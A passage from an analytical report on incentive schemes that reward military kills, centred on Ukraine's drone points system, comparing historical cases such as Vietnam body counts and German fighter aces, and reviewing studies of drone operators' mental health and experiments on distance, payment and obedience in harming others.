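*Killer Incentives*, an earlier version of the study by Ager, Bursztyn and Voth, reported that the best pilots scored more and died no more often, while average pilots gained only a few victories and died at a much higher rate. The contrast is less clear in the published estimates. The best pilots' risk of death may well have risen too, but the estimate is too imprecise to tell. Average pilots also improved slightly more in proportion to their usual scores, by about 47% compared with 42% for the best pilots.

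Average pilots normally shot down about 50 aircraft for each pilot lost, based on the sample's averages. By a rough calculation, their extra victories came at a rate of about 14 for each extra pilot lost. This is consistent with pilots lowering their threshold for attacking, with the additional attacks going worse than the usual ones.

The study is evidence against treating Ukraine's public rankings as harmless. News about a distant acquaintance affected the outcome of dogfights, even though once a fight had begun, a pilot was beyond any superior's control and had to decide alone whether to press on or break off. Ukraine's leaderboard ranks units rather than individuals, which may weaken the rivalry among pilots while strengthening it among commanders.

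A bad decision also puts different people at risk. A German pilot who chased a doubtful victory risked his own life, and fear must have held many pilots back. An FPV pilot in a cellar faces danger too, but attacking a doubtful figure on the screen adds little to it, and the person on the screen bears the risk of a mistake. Ager and colleagues did not measure harm to protected people, so their results show that recognition can change a decision to attack, but not that it makes pilots less careful about whom they attack.

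### The body count in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam had no front line to judge progress by, and they relied heavily on the number of enemy dead. Acemoglu and colleagues draw on histories by James William Gibson and Nick Turse to describe the results. Officers needed a high body count for promotion, and many senior officers set "production quotas" for their units. Soldiers with confirmed kills could receive three days at the beach, extra beer or lighter duties. One veteran remembered a rule of thumb for counting: "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC" (Viet Cong).

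Operation Speedy Express is the best-known example. From December 1968 to May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division fought in the densely populated Mekong Delta and reported 10,899 enemy dead, but only 748 captured weapons. The division explained the gap by saying that helicopters had killed many guerrillas at night and that many carried no weapon of their own. In 1972, after *Newsweek* questioned the figures, the army's inspector general reviewed the operation. His office could not determine an exact number but concluded that there may have been between 5,000 and 7,000 civilian casualties. The army kept this estimate secret for decades.

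Outsiders had reason to doubt the body count because it exceeded the number of weapons recovered. Colombian soldiers prevented that kind of discrepancy by planting a gun on each victim.

American soldiers in the delta also had less need to stage anything, because they could fire at distant figures in a combat zone and count whoever died without deciding to murder a civilian. The danger in a drone war is closer to this than to the Colombian killings, because a drone crew that accepts weaker evidence will usually believe, or half believe, that the target is a soldier.

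### Cash in Russia and the Philippines

Russia pays its soldiers for destroying enemy equipment. In June 2023 its defence ministry said that more than 10,000 servicemen had received bonuses for some 16,000 destroyed items. The rates included 100,000 roubles for a tank and 300,000 for an aircraft. A Russian company, Fores, promised 5 million roubles for the first American Abrams or German Leopard 2 tank. Such payments could tempt a soldier to claim a wreck that someone else had hit. They give him less reason to shoot a person whose status as a target is in doubt, because an enemy tank is a lawful target and hard to mistake for anything else.

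Police in the Philippines had an incentive to kill people rather than arrest them. An officer told Amnesty International, in testimony that Acemoglu and colleagues quote, that headquarters secretly paid between 8,000 and 15,000 pesos (about $160 to $300) for each person killed in anti-drug operations, and nothing for an arrest. The unit split the money. The Amnesty report links these payments to systematic killings of civilians, so sharing a reward among colleagues does not by itself make it safe. However, the officers received cash for themselves, which is a more personal gain than a drone for the unit.

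### Proof and audit compared with Ukraine

| Case | Who gains | Proof of a kill | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Soldiers and officers, through money, leave and promotion | A body, often with a planted weapon | The army, then local prosecutors and courts |
| United States in Vietnam | Officers through promotion, soldiers through leave and privileges | The unit's count of bodies | The unit's own superiors |
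| German fighter pilots | Individual pilots, through medals and fame | A witness report and sometimes a wreck | A special staff at air force headquarters |
| Ukraine | Units, through equipment | Video of the approach and of the result | Reviewers at Brave1 |

Ukraine's checks look most like those of the German air force, which rejected many claims. It credited the ace Heinz Knoke with 33 victories and refused another 19. Ager and colleagues counted only confirmed victories and still found that rivalry drove pilots to take deadlier risks. Rewarding kills can therefore distort decisions even when the count is honest.

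Video makes Colombian-style fabrication much harder. A Ukrainian crew would have to stage an attack for two cameras and get the recordings past reviewers outside its unit. Colombian soldiers needed only a body and a cover story, and the commanders who received their reports often wanted high numbers too. Acemoglu and colleagues quote the economist Canice Prendergast's rule against performance pay where one person "both diagnoses and cures the problem". A Colombian unit decided who was a guerrilla, killed him and certified the result, while a Ukrainian unit decides who is a target but has its hits certified by somebody else.

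In a footnote to their model, Acemoglu and colleagues mention that α could be split into two values, one for deliberate murders and one for people killed by mistake during real operations. They lacked the data to separate the two in Colombia, but the distinction suits Ukraine well. Two videos should bring the first value close to zero. They reduce the second much less, because a recording of a man collapsing in a field proves that the drone hit him but may not show whether he was a civilian or had tried to surrender.

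Wrongful strikes of this kind may also go undiscovered for a long time. In Soacha, the dead had families nearby and a national press that could take up their case. The relatives of a Russian soldier killed while surrendering cannot easily complain to a Ukrainian court, and his comrades may not know how he died. When a Ukrainian civilian is killed near the front, relatives and local officials might ask questions, but in an evacuated village under fire from both sides, they may never learn whose drone it was.

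Ukraine's rewards differ from Colombia's in two ways that should protect people. The points go to units, and capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one. A Colombian brigade commander, by contrast, told a subordinate to "talk to me about killings" when the alternative was capture, according to one of his soldiers. The first difference is shrinking, because the army reform that Felber describes has introduced cash bonuses for kills.

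A foreign army would find it easier to copy Ukraine's list of points than its method of verifying kills. Ukraine can check strikes because a second drone often films them and every unit uploads its footage to the same system. An army without that coverage would have to rely on its units' own reports of who had died, as American commanders did in the Mekong Delta.

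## Health studies of drone crews

Military psychologists have surveyed drone crews for well over a decade, mostly in the US Air Force, to find out whether killing people or watching them die on a screen harms the crews. The results are relevant to scored strikes because people often read distress as a sign that an operator takes killing seriously, and calm as a sign that killing has become a game to the operator.

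### What the questionnaires measure

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a lasting reaction to a deadly or terrifying event, in which people relive the event, avoid reminders of it and stay on edge. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) used a standard checklist of 17 symptoms. Operators rated how much each symptom had bothered them in the past month from 1 to 5, so totals could range from 17 to 85. To meet the symptom criteria, an operator had to rate at least one symptom of reliving, three of avoidance and two of being on edge at 3 or higher.

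Burnout is a reaction to work rather than to a particular event. Chappelle and colleagues summarise a 2011 survey of 296 Air Force operators. Between 14% and 26%, depending on the measure or group, were highly exhausted, meaning they felt drained or "used up" at least one day a week, and 7% to 17% were highly cynical about the value of their work.

Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, failing to prevent or witnessing acts that violate one's moral beliefs. None of the 17 questions on the PTSD checklist is about guilt or shame, so researchers using it could find little PTSD among operators who are deeply troubled by their own actions. The final draft of the US defence bill for 2026 included a requirement for the Pentagon to study moral injury, PTSD and burnout in drone operators and analysts, according to DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone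 operators, analysts* (2025).

### How common PTSD is

For the 2014 study, commanders emailed a survey to all Predator and Reaper operators based in the continental United States, and 1,084 of them (49%) took part. Forty-seven, or 4.3%, met the symptom criteria. Only 17, or 1.6%, had a total score of 50 or more, a common cut-off for a high risk of PTSD. In an earlier in-person survey of 670 operators, with a response rate of 39%, 5% had reached that cut-off, so the comparable figures are 5% and 1.6%. Chappelle and colleagues suggest that the fall may be due to the change in method or to help from the psychologists whom the Air Force had since placed in operators' units.

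Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, used medical records instead. They followed 678,548 enlisted soldiers between 2012 and 2014, including 2,856 who served as drone operators. Doctors diagnosed PTSD in 3.26% of the operators and 6.87% of the other soldiers. After adjusting for age, time since deployment and other differences, operators were still 34% less likely to receive a diagnosis.

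The Israeli Air Force offered questionnaires to all its drone squadrons in 2014, and 41 operators and trainees at one base completed at least some of them. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) found no clinical PTSD among them, but 22% had mild depression. Those with more than three years in the job scored twice as high for depression as newer operators. With so few people and so many comparisons, that difference could easily be due to chance.

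Wood, Chappelle and colleagues, in *Prevalence of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operators*, studied US Air Force crews with clinical interviews as well as questionnaires. According to Gal and colleagues, Wood's team found no current PTSD resulting from remote warfare.

| Operators | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force | Medical records | Under 1% diagnosed with and treated for PTSD |
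| US Air Force, 670 people | In-person survey | 5% scored 50 or more |
| US Air Force, 1,084 people | Online survey | 1.6% scored 50 or more, 4.3% met the symptom criteria |
| US Air Force, survey published in 2019 | Survey | 6.2% met the symptom criteria |
| US Army, 2,856 people | Medical records | 3.3% diagnosed |
| US Air Force | Clinical interviews | No current PTSD from remote warfare |
| Israeli Air Force, 41 people | Questionnaires | No clinical PTSD |

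### The figure of 8.2%

*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review by doctors at Chinese military hospitals, says that 8.2% of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months, citing Nelson and colleagues. That figure does not appear in the cited paper, which gives a rate of 3.26% over an observation period that averaged about two and a half years for the whole study population. If operators were observed for about as long as everyone else, the rate over 24 months would be roughly 2.6%, about a third of the review's figure.

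The review also contradicts itself about PTSD. It says the disorder is as common among drone operators as among certain combat troops, and sometimes more common, but it puts the rate at 10–18% for deployed combat troops and 8.2% for drone operators. It cites Nelson and colleagues as evidence that crews who carry out strikes suffer more burnout than crews who only watch, but they neither measured burnout nor separated those groups. For another claim about operators' burnout, it cites a study of young people with complex PTSD and one of parents and children in Ukraine. The review is therefore a poor basis for any claim about how common these conditions are.

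### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread in reported rates comes from how researchers define a case. In the 2014 survey, the same answers gave a rate of 1.6% when counting operators who scored 50 or more, and 4.3% when counting those who met the symptom criteria. The rate would have been 7.9% if the researchers had counted everyone who scored at least 37, the lowest score of anyone who met the criteria.

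Rates are higher still for broader categories such as psychological distress. According to Nelson and colleagues, *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (2014), another Air Force survey, found that 10.7% of operators reported high distress. Cécile Gorin, a French military psychiatrist, told The Hospitalist that nearly half of drone operators show signs of psychological distress, mainly anxiety. Her figure is consistent with a PTSD rate of 4%, because many anxious people do not have PTSD.

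Operators also have reasons to hide symptoms. A diagnosis can stop them from flying, which may be why so few cases appear in Air Force medical records. Anonymous surveys should encourage more honesty, but the operators in the 2014 study were invited by their commanders and could answer at their workstations during duty hours. Chappelle and colleagues acknowledge that some may have doubted their anonymity. The Israeli researchers had the same worry about their small community of operators.

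Half of the Air Force operators did not respond, and nobody knows how they differed from those who did. The true rate would be about 6.5% if nonrespondents met the PTSD criteria twice as often as respondents, and about 2% if none of them did. People with symptoms might avoid such a survey or welcome the chance to report their symptoms.

Whether drone operators suffer more than combat troops depends on which troops they are compared with. Chappelle and colleagues cite one study that found PTSD in 7.6–8.7% of combat-exposed personnel and another that put it at 10–18%. Nelson and colleagues compared operators with all other enlisted soldiers, 39% of whom had never deployed, so their result does not show how operators compare with infantry. Selection also matters, because drone operators in Nelson and colleagues' study had higher aptitude scores than other soldiers, and Israeli operators go through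 a demanding selection process. Surveys of serving crews also exclude people who left because of the strain.

### Work, killing and helplessness

In the 2014 survey, operators who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely to meet the PTSD criteria as those who worked less, and those with more than two years in the post were 2.6 times as likely as newer operators. Both estimates are imprecise, and together the two factors explained only about 3% of the variation. Operators who work longer hours also see more of the war. Chappelle and colleagues did not ask which traumatic events each person had seen, so they could not separate the effects of exhaustion from those of exposure to such events.

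Wood's study offers some evidence that the work itself causes distress. Gal and colleagues report that the more distressed operators did not regard remote warfare as a significant cause. Those operators may have been right, but they may also have found it easier to complain about night shifts than about killing.

American crews sometimes watch a man for days before a strike and see his family and daily routine. Researchers suspect that this builds empathy and makes his death harder to bear. An FPV pilot usually sees the target for minutes or seconds, so this source of distress should matter less in Ukraine, except for reconnaissance crews and pilots who follow one person for hours.

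Seeing the aftermath may matter more there. Gorin describes images of destruction as a major risk factor for PTSD, particularly when bombing has harmed civilians. Under the Army of Drones Bonus, a unit must film the result of a strike and submit the video to earn points, so somebody has to watch the body on the ground closely enough to show that the strike succeeded. That could make the death more real to the crew, or it could make looking at bodies a routine administrative task.

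### Ukrainian crews under attack

Unlike American crews, who can drive home after a shift, Ukrainian FPV crews live near the front, and Russian forces hunt them. Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia (2026) interviewed 39 former operators between March and May 2026 for *UAV Operators’ Return to Civilian Life*. All had served in the combat area and left the military within the previous two years, and 32 had flown strike missions.

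The veterans described themselves as priority targets. Some had crossed open or mined ground to recover lost drones. One had spent nine months at the front with only 21 days away, 14 of them in hospital. FPV goggles added to the danger because a pilot wearing them could not see what was happening nearby. One veteran explained that the goggles could also make a target harder to follow, because the pilot could not see the reconnaissance video or a colleague pointing to where the target had gone.

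When Skorokhod and colleagues asked veterans directly whether a strike resembled a computer game, the veterans said it did not. The researchers had expected screens to make combat feel less real. Several veterans said it felt real because they shared a radio with the infantry and heard screams and news of deaths. But one, who described a completed strike as "just another tick in a report", said he could cope only by treating what he saw as unreal.

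The hardest missions were often those on which operators could not fire. Reconnaissance pilots guided assault groups whose members they knew, saw them wounded or surrounded, and could do nothing to help. Some regretted that they could not strike. Such experiences give operators a motive to fire that is unrelated to points and that a commander might consider entirely proper.

Veteran Hub's *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life* (2026), a short summary of the same study, concludes that most operators did not find striking the enemy traumatic. The interviews are weak support for that conclusion because the interviewers avoided detailed questions about losses and potentially traumatic experiences so as not to harm participants. The sample was also made up of volunteers and excluded veterans with combat injuries who could not live independently. The full report states that its findings do not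 apply to all operators, and it gives no rate of PTSD or moral injury.

Higher figures from Ukraine can also mislead if they are read as rates for drone crews. In Health.mil's *Beyond the battlefield* (2025), Oleh Berezyuk, who directs psychological care at a hospital in Lviv, says that 70% of patients report signs of burnout and 38% have PTSD. These patients are soldiers and civilians who suffer from the effects of drone warfare.

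The study's listed interview topics do not include points, rankings or competition between units, but one veteran described his own kind of "gamification". He tried striking with different weapons and in areas of varying difficulty, which improved his skills and his reputation as a pilot. Another recalled a period when he would not have his morning coffee until he had killed an enemy soldier. Neither man mentioned earning anything for a strike, so pilots can evidently set themselves levels and targets without a government scheme. The interviews do not show whether official points strengthen this habit.

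### Distress and judgment

A person's feelings after a strike are a poor guide to how well they made the decision. Suppose one pilot checks a target for an hour, kills a man who is plainly an enemy soldier, and sleeps badly for months because he saw the man's face. Another fires at a vague figure, assumes it was a soldier, and sleeps well. A health survey would record harm only in the first pilot. His distress shows that he registered what he had done, but his decision was the sounder one because he had checked the target.

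Calm is just as hard to interpret. An operator may appear calm because he is confident that the strike was lawful and saved his comrades, because he is hiding his feelings, or because he has stopped having them. Emotional numbness is one of the 17 symptoms on the PTSD checklist, and 62% of the operators who met the criteria in the 2014 survey reported it. A flat voice on the radio can therefore be a sign of injury, even though an observer might take it for indifference.

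Numbness could still affect later decisions. Several Ukrainian veterans said that killing had become routine, and one no longer saw enemy soldiers as people like himself. A pilot in that state might be slower to recognise a raised hand as a reason to stop. He might also follow the rules more steadily than a pilot who is angry or afraid. The interviews documented the change in feeling but did not test whether it affected the choice of targets.

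The veterans' accounts of civilians are more informative because they concern decisions. Many described a rule against striking when civilians were in the target area, and said that the unit or a higher command usually decided such cases. One recalled Russian soldiers in a building with civilians sheltering in the basement. The crew could have dropped a munition there but held back, a decision that strike totals do not include.

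Other strikes went ahead although civilians were present. One participant explained that the brigade's mission was to protect its infantry. Some argued that civilians who stay in a combat zone accept the risk, but civilians do not lose their legal protection by staying. These accounts show that crews noticed civilians and sometimes decided against a strike because of them. They don't show how often this happened, or whether a reward would have changed the crews' decisions.

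### Fatigue and mistakes

Fatigue may influence decisions more directly than distress does. About a third of the operators in the 2014 survey had trouble sleeping. Chappelle and colleagues cite research linking poor sleep to problems with attention, memory and reasoning, all of which an operator needs to identify a target. Gal and colleagues warn that long periods of vigilance lead to fatigue and could eventually harm performance. But neither study measured mistakes, so neither shows that tired crews strike more wrong targets.

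Many of the Ukrainian veterans had worked shifts that broke up their sleep, and they could spend part of an eight-hour break making repairs and preparing for the next mission. Skorokhod and colleagues mention Ukrainian studies of fatigue in drone operators and of how light, temperature and noise affect their ability to perform combat tasks. This kind of performance is related to targeting error, but a pilot can fly accurately and still hit a person he has misidentified.

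The closest direct evidence comes from the shooting experiment in which military personnel hit more enemies and more friends when the images were less clear. It shows that poor information can increase errors under stress, but it does not isolate the effect of missing a night's sleep. In signal detection terms, tiredness would probably lower d′, since a tired operator notices less. Tiredness could also move the threshold for firing in either direction, since one exhausted pilot might shoot to get the job over with while another might hesitate.

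Researchers could test this by grading strike videos and matching the grades to duty rosters. They could also grade videos to study a change in the points. The rosters could show whether units near a points target keep tired crews flying longer. Some commanders already guard against this pressure. One veteran remembered his commander gathering the crew and insisting that everyone get enough sleep because there was "a lot of work".

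## Experiments on distance, payment and willingness to harm

Many people assume that killing is easier from far away. Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who taught psychology at West Point, gave this idea its best-known form in *On Killing* (1995). He argued that most people strongly resist killing someone, and that this resistance weakens with distance. He ranked ways of killing by distance, from bombing and artillery fire to bayonets and bare hands. He wrote that he had never found anyone who refused to kill at the longest range.

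Historians dispute part of Grossman's evidence. For his claim that soldiers resist killing, he relied heavily on S. L. A. Marshall, an army historian who wrote in 1947 that no more than a quarter of American riflemen in combat had fired at the enemy. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notes contained no such counts, and that an officer who had accompanied him did not remember him asking soldiers whether they had fired. Even a reliable figure would not show why riflemen held their fire, since a frightened man may not want to give away his position. Grossman's distance scale rests mostly on memoirs and interviews, and bomber crews differ from infantry in many ways besides distance. Petras, ten Oever and Jansma (2016), in *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, noted that writers on morality often mention proximity but few researchers had tested its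 effects systematically.

### What a drone camera changes

Moral distance is the weakening of a person's sense that they are harming someone, caused by physical distance, screens or abstraction. These causes usually occur together in Grossman's examples. A bomber crew in 1944 flew miles above its victims, could not see them, and thought of the target as a rail yard.

An FPV drone pilot sits kilometres from the target but may see a man's face. The scheme also gives that man a value in points, which is an abstract way to think of him however clear the picture is. Moving the pilot further back would change neither the picture nor the points, so experiments on distance are useful here only if they separate the effects of physical distance, seeing the target and thinking of him abstractly.

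### Milgram's victims, near and far

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told volunteers to give a "learner" stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. Milgram varied the learner's position, with 40 participants in each version:

| Position of the learner | Participants who went to the maximum of 450 volts |
|---|---|
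| In another room, heard only when he pounded on the wall | 26 (65%) |
| In another room, with audible protests | 25 (62.5%) |
| In the same room | 16 (40%) |
| In the same room, with the participant forcing his hand onto a plate | 12 (30%) |

Hearing the learner protest barely changed participants' willingness to harm him, but being in the same room reduced it. In the same room, the participant and the learner could see each other. A drone pilot can see the soldier on the screen, but the soldier cannot see the pilot.

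Two other versions resemble a drone crew's situation more closely. In one, another person pressed the switch while the participant only helped with the test, and 37 of 40 participants continued to the end. A navigator or a soldier who marks targets is in a similar position. In the other, the experimenter gave his orders by telephone, and only about a fifth of participants obeyed fully. Distance from the person giving orders can therefore make refusal easier, which is a reason not to assume that a remote crew will obey every order from the command post.

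Haslam, Loughnan and Perry's *Meta-Milgram* (2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment, in which 43.6% of 740 participants gave the maximum shock. It found that obedience was affected by the learner's proximity, the directness of the harm and six other factors, including the experimenter's distance. But the separate effect of each feature is uncertain, because the paper coded 14 features of only 21 versions, many of which differed in several ways at once.

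Ethics rules now prevent a full repetition of Milgram's experiment. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) stopped at 150 volts, and 36 of the 40 people in the usual role pressed all ten switches. Their result supports Milgram's finding that most people obey, at least up to that point, but they tested the effect of the participant's role, not the victim's distance.

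### Ladybugs in the next room

Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested the effect of distance without anyone ordering participants to kill more. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes their 2017 experiment, in which 317 students operated a machine that appeared to grind up ladybugs. Each student had ten insects and had to kill at least two. The machine was fake, and no insects died. Some students sat two feet from the machine. Others watched and heard it by video link, and the researchers told half of this group that it was in the same building and the other half that it was across the country.

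Students in the same room killed fewer insects than those on the video link, among whom the supposed distance made no significant difference. If the same holds for drones, watching a screen makes a pilot more detached than being present would, but a pilot fifteen kilometres from the target is no more detached than one three kilometres away.

That step had a weaker effect when members of the same team repeated the experiment. *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 205 students. Those in the same room killed an average of 4.37 insects beyond the required two, and those on the video link killed 4.96. The difference could easily be due to chance (d = 0.18, p = 0.19, where d is the gap in standard deviations). Remote students felt less bad about the killing, averaging 5.06 out of 9 for negative feelings, compared with 5.91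 for those in the room (d = 0.42).

The first experiment had found the reverse, a difference in killing but not in feelings. Katz and colleagues point out that both effects ran in the same direction in both experiments, and that their sample was too small to detect a slight increase in killing reliably. They also found that students who felt less bad killed more, which they take as a sign that bad feelings hold people back. But they measured the feelings after the killing, and the students who killed eight ladybugs may never have minded killing them.

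The students' answers about the experience itself are more relevant to drones. Students using the video link found the task no less vivid but felt further from the insects, and this sense of distance was associated with milder feelings. A clear picture may therefore not fully make up for being outside the room.

### Ten euros for a mouse

The ladybug experiments offered no reward for killing, but Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, offered people money to let a real mouse die. The mice were healthy but surplus to a laboratory's needs. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that participants first saw a picture of a mouse and a video of how it would die. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46% were willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less.

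Other participants traded with each other. A seller was responsible for a mouse and could bargain with a buyer over money that the two would receive only if the mouse died. About 72% of sellers agreed to let the mouse die for €10 or less when there was one buyer and one seller, and about 76% did in a larger market. Falk and Szech concluded that markets weaken people's concern for harm to others. One explanation is that traders share the responsibility. Another is that a seller in a large market can say somebody else will make the deal anyway. A drone pilot could say much the same when several crews are chasing one soldier, as they did in Kherson.

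The comparison is flawed, however, because people deciding alone chose once, while traders had repeated chances to make a deal. Other economists later reproduced the gap but found a similar decline among people who faced the choice repeatedly outside a market, so repetition may explain more of the gap than trading does. If so, the results are, if anything, more worrying for drone crews, who make the same kind of decision many times a week.

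All of these participants could earn money, so the experiment does not show how many would have let the mouse die without payment. They also had no other reason to want it dead, whereas a Ukrainian pilot has strong reasons to kill a Russian soldier even without points.

### Shocks under orders

Pilots also act on orders, and the neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has studied how orders affect a person's sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action and its results. In her experiments, one volunteer can press a key that gives another volunteer a real, painful shock, in return for a small payment. Sometimes the volunteer chooses freely, and sometimes an experimenter gives an order. A tone follows each key press, and the volunteer estimates the delay between the two in milliseconds.

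The perceived delay between an action and its effect is an indirect measure of a person's sense of agency. People usually perceive a shorter delay when they act voluntarily than when something else makes their finger move. In a 2016 experiment, volunteers estimated the delay at 367 milliseconds on average after a free choice and 426 after an order. Caspar's team inferred that orders had reduced the volunteers' sense of agency.

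Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues then compared civilians with Belgian soldiers in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (2020). Their first study analysed 39 students and 38 first-year officer cadets, all men. The students again perceived shorter delays when they chose freely than when they obeyed orders, but the cadets' estimates were long even after free choices, as if choosing felt like obeying. In the second study, 27 privates showed the same pattern as the first-year cadets, while 30 senior cadets, after about five years of officer training, responded much as the civilians had.

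Officers learn that they will answer for their decisions, which Caspar and colleagues suggest may restore their sense of agency. The study compared different people at one time, so it cannot prove that training caused the difference between officers and privates. It would still be worth knowing whether drone pilots, many of whom are not officers, resemble the privates.

Researchers also disagree about what the measure shows. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites recent studies in which people perceived similarly shortened delays without intending any action, and *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* describes research that attributes the shortening to a link between cause and effect. If this research is right, estimates of the delay may reveal little about responsibility.

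Actual refusals are easier to interpret. For *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025) told 53 officer cadets and 56 civilians that they were free to ignore orders. In each of two rounds, the experimenter ordered participants to give 80 shocks, and they earned five cents for each one they gave. Cadets gave their earnings to charity because they may not earn extra money on duty. Every cadet refused at least once. In one round, 62% of cadets and 75% of civilians refused at least a tenth of the orders to shock. In the other, 66% of cadets and 71% of civilians did.

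Cadets were somewhat more obedient than civilians. Five civilians often gave shocks when ordered not to, which no cadet did. Military training may make people less likely both to refuse a bad order and to do harm on their own initiative. Cadets who felt sorrier about the shocks refused more of them. When disobeying, cadets appeared to have a lower sense of agency than civilians, but a second statistical method did not support that difference.

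### Points and game-like shooting

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned some people to receive points for harming others and the rest to receive none, when the harm was real or participants believed it was. Several laboratory studies have examined closely related questions.

The closest experiment tested reactions. In *The effects of gamelike features on cognitive test performance*, Lumsden, Skinner and colleagues (2016) asked 287 people to press a key quickly when certain pictures appeared and not to press it for others. One group saw green and red objects, a second saw the same objects and earned points, and a third played a sheriff shooting cartoon cowboys and sparing civilians.

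Points made the task more enjoyable and left performance almost unchanged, which is mild evidence against the fear that points by themselves make people trigger-happy. The sheriff game raised the rate of wrong presses by 28%, but Lumsden and colleagues attribute this to the pictures, since a cowboy is harder to tell from a civilian than green is from red. The findings have limited relevance to Ukraine because the scoring penalised mistakes, and Ukraine's scheme has no known penalty of this kind. Fast correct presses earned points with a multiplier that doubled every five trials, and one wrong press reset it. A player with a multiplier of eight who reacted in 400 milliseconds earned 160 points, but the same press would have earned only 20 after a mistake.

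Psychologists who study police shootings have long used points as well. *Pulling away from the trigger* describes a version in which participants have 630 milliseconds to decide whether to shoot, and earn 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. The original version also took away 20 points for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. With equal numbers of armed and unarmed men, the formula for the best threshold gives β = (5 + 20) / (10 + 40), or 0.5, so a player who cared only about points should shoot whenever the chance that the man is armed exceeds one in three. Everyone in such an experiment usually plays under the same rule, so the results do not show how the points affect decisions to shoot.

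Petras and colleagues had 15 people shoot soldiers and spare civilians in a virtual desert, sometimes from eye level about two metres away and sometimes from above. Another 15 people only had to spot the soldiers. Brain recordings suggested that the shooters were less alert when they looked from above, and that the view made no such difference to the spotters. But the shooters were as fast and as accurate from above as at eye level. They made errors in under 4% of trials, so the task may have been too easy to reveal a change in judgment.

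The story attached to a score can also affect how people behave. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study in which 44 people aimed at clusters of dots in two simulations that differed only in their story, one about bombing enemies and the other about dropping ammunition to allies. Participants behaved differently in the two, and Jarbo, who led the study, concluded that people respond to what they think they are losing as well as to how much. This gives some reason to doubt that a score makes people forget what it stands for. *Testing Moral Disengagement and Proteus Effect Predictions on Feelings of Guilt* also varied the story, casting players as police officers or criminals, but was not designed to compare scored with unscored shooting.

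These experiments are small or brief, and none puts a living creature at risk. The experiment missing from this research would be fairly simple to run. Trained operators would judge recorded drone footage of fighters, civilians and surrendering soldiers, and half of the operators would earn points towards real equipment. Researchers would then compare the two groups' d′ (how well they distinguish legitimate targets from other people) and threshold for firing.

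### Excuses that a points table could supply

The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people with ordinary moral standards do harm without condemning themselves, and he listed eight of them. Three depend little on points, because soldiers whose country is under invasion already have reasons to believe they serve a worthy cause, to compare their acts with worse ones, and to blame the victim.

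The most obvious effect of a points table is euphemism. When Fedorov said "That's six points" about the figure in the dark, he described a strike without mentioning a person. Armies used euphemisms such as "target" and "eliminated" long before points tables, so the points may add little to the habit.

Bandura distinguished displacing responsibility onto an authority from diffusing it through a group. The points scheme could encourage both, since ministers set the values, reviewers approve the hit and the whole unit receives the drones. *Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) tested how responsibility divides when one volunteer orders another to give shocks. Sense of agency fell both in the volunteers who obeyed and in those who gave the orders. If the measure is sound, a chain of command can leave nobody feeling fully responsible. An army has such a chain with or without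 points, though, and rankings could even strengthen the feeling of responsibility by making a unit proud to claim each hit as its own.

Dehumanisation means denying that victims have human qualities. A table that lists infantrymen beside tanks puts people and machines on one scale, which is subtler than calling the enemy vermin. Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, single out open dehumanisation as the kind that most strongly affects support for violence between groups. Webber (2014), in *The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing*, cautions that weaknesses in earlier studies make it hard to be sure that dehumanisation causes the violence.

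Psychologists found in five experiments that dehumanising language made people more willing to harm strangers for money, but not more willing to harm them for having behaved immorally. Soldiers who kill because they think it is right may not need to see the enemy as less than human. Awarding points for strikes adds gain as a reason to kill, and with it a motive to stop seeing the enemy as human. Offering more points for prisoners works against that motive.

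Bandura's remaining mechanism, ignoring or minimising the consequences, fits the scheme badly, because units have to film the result.

### Seeing the man on the screen

Some observers reject the idea that drones make killing remote. Harbaugh contrasts drone pilots with artillerymen, because pilots pick out individuals and sometimes see panic on their faces, and calls such killing "as intimate as it is efficient". *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of technology for crisis management, concludes from research on drone operators that physical removal does not reliably create moral distance. An operator may see a person's body up close but be unable to help, and faces none of the danger that lets other soldiers feel they have permission to kill. (Ukrainian crews do face danger, so the last point applies less to them.)

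Drone pilots' close view of their targets is a good objection to Grossman's scale, which would put them near the bomber crews. It is less reassuring about their judgment, because a close view can make a death harder to live with afterwards without making the pilot slower to cause it. The pilots Harbaugh describes saw their targets panic and struck anyway, which the law permits if the panicking man is still fighting. The same view could help a pilot notice that a man has given up, if the picture stays clear and the pilot is looking for signs of it.

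### From students to soldiers

A student who hesitates to kill a ladybug has no reason to do it except that a researcher asked, whereas a soldier has trained to kill, and letting an enemy go may lead to a friend's death. Training and the war have probably removed much of whatever reluctance the laboratory measures before soldiers are offered any points. It is therefore unsafe to assume that an effect would be the same size in soldiers, and Katz and colleagues warn against treating their task as equivalent to killing in war.

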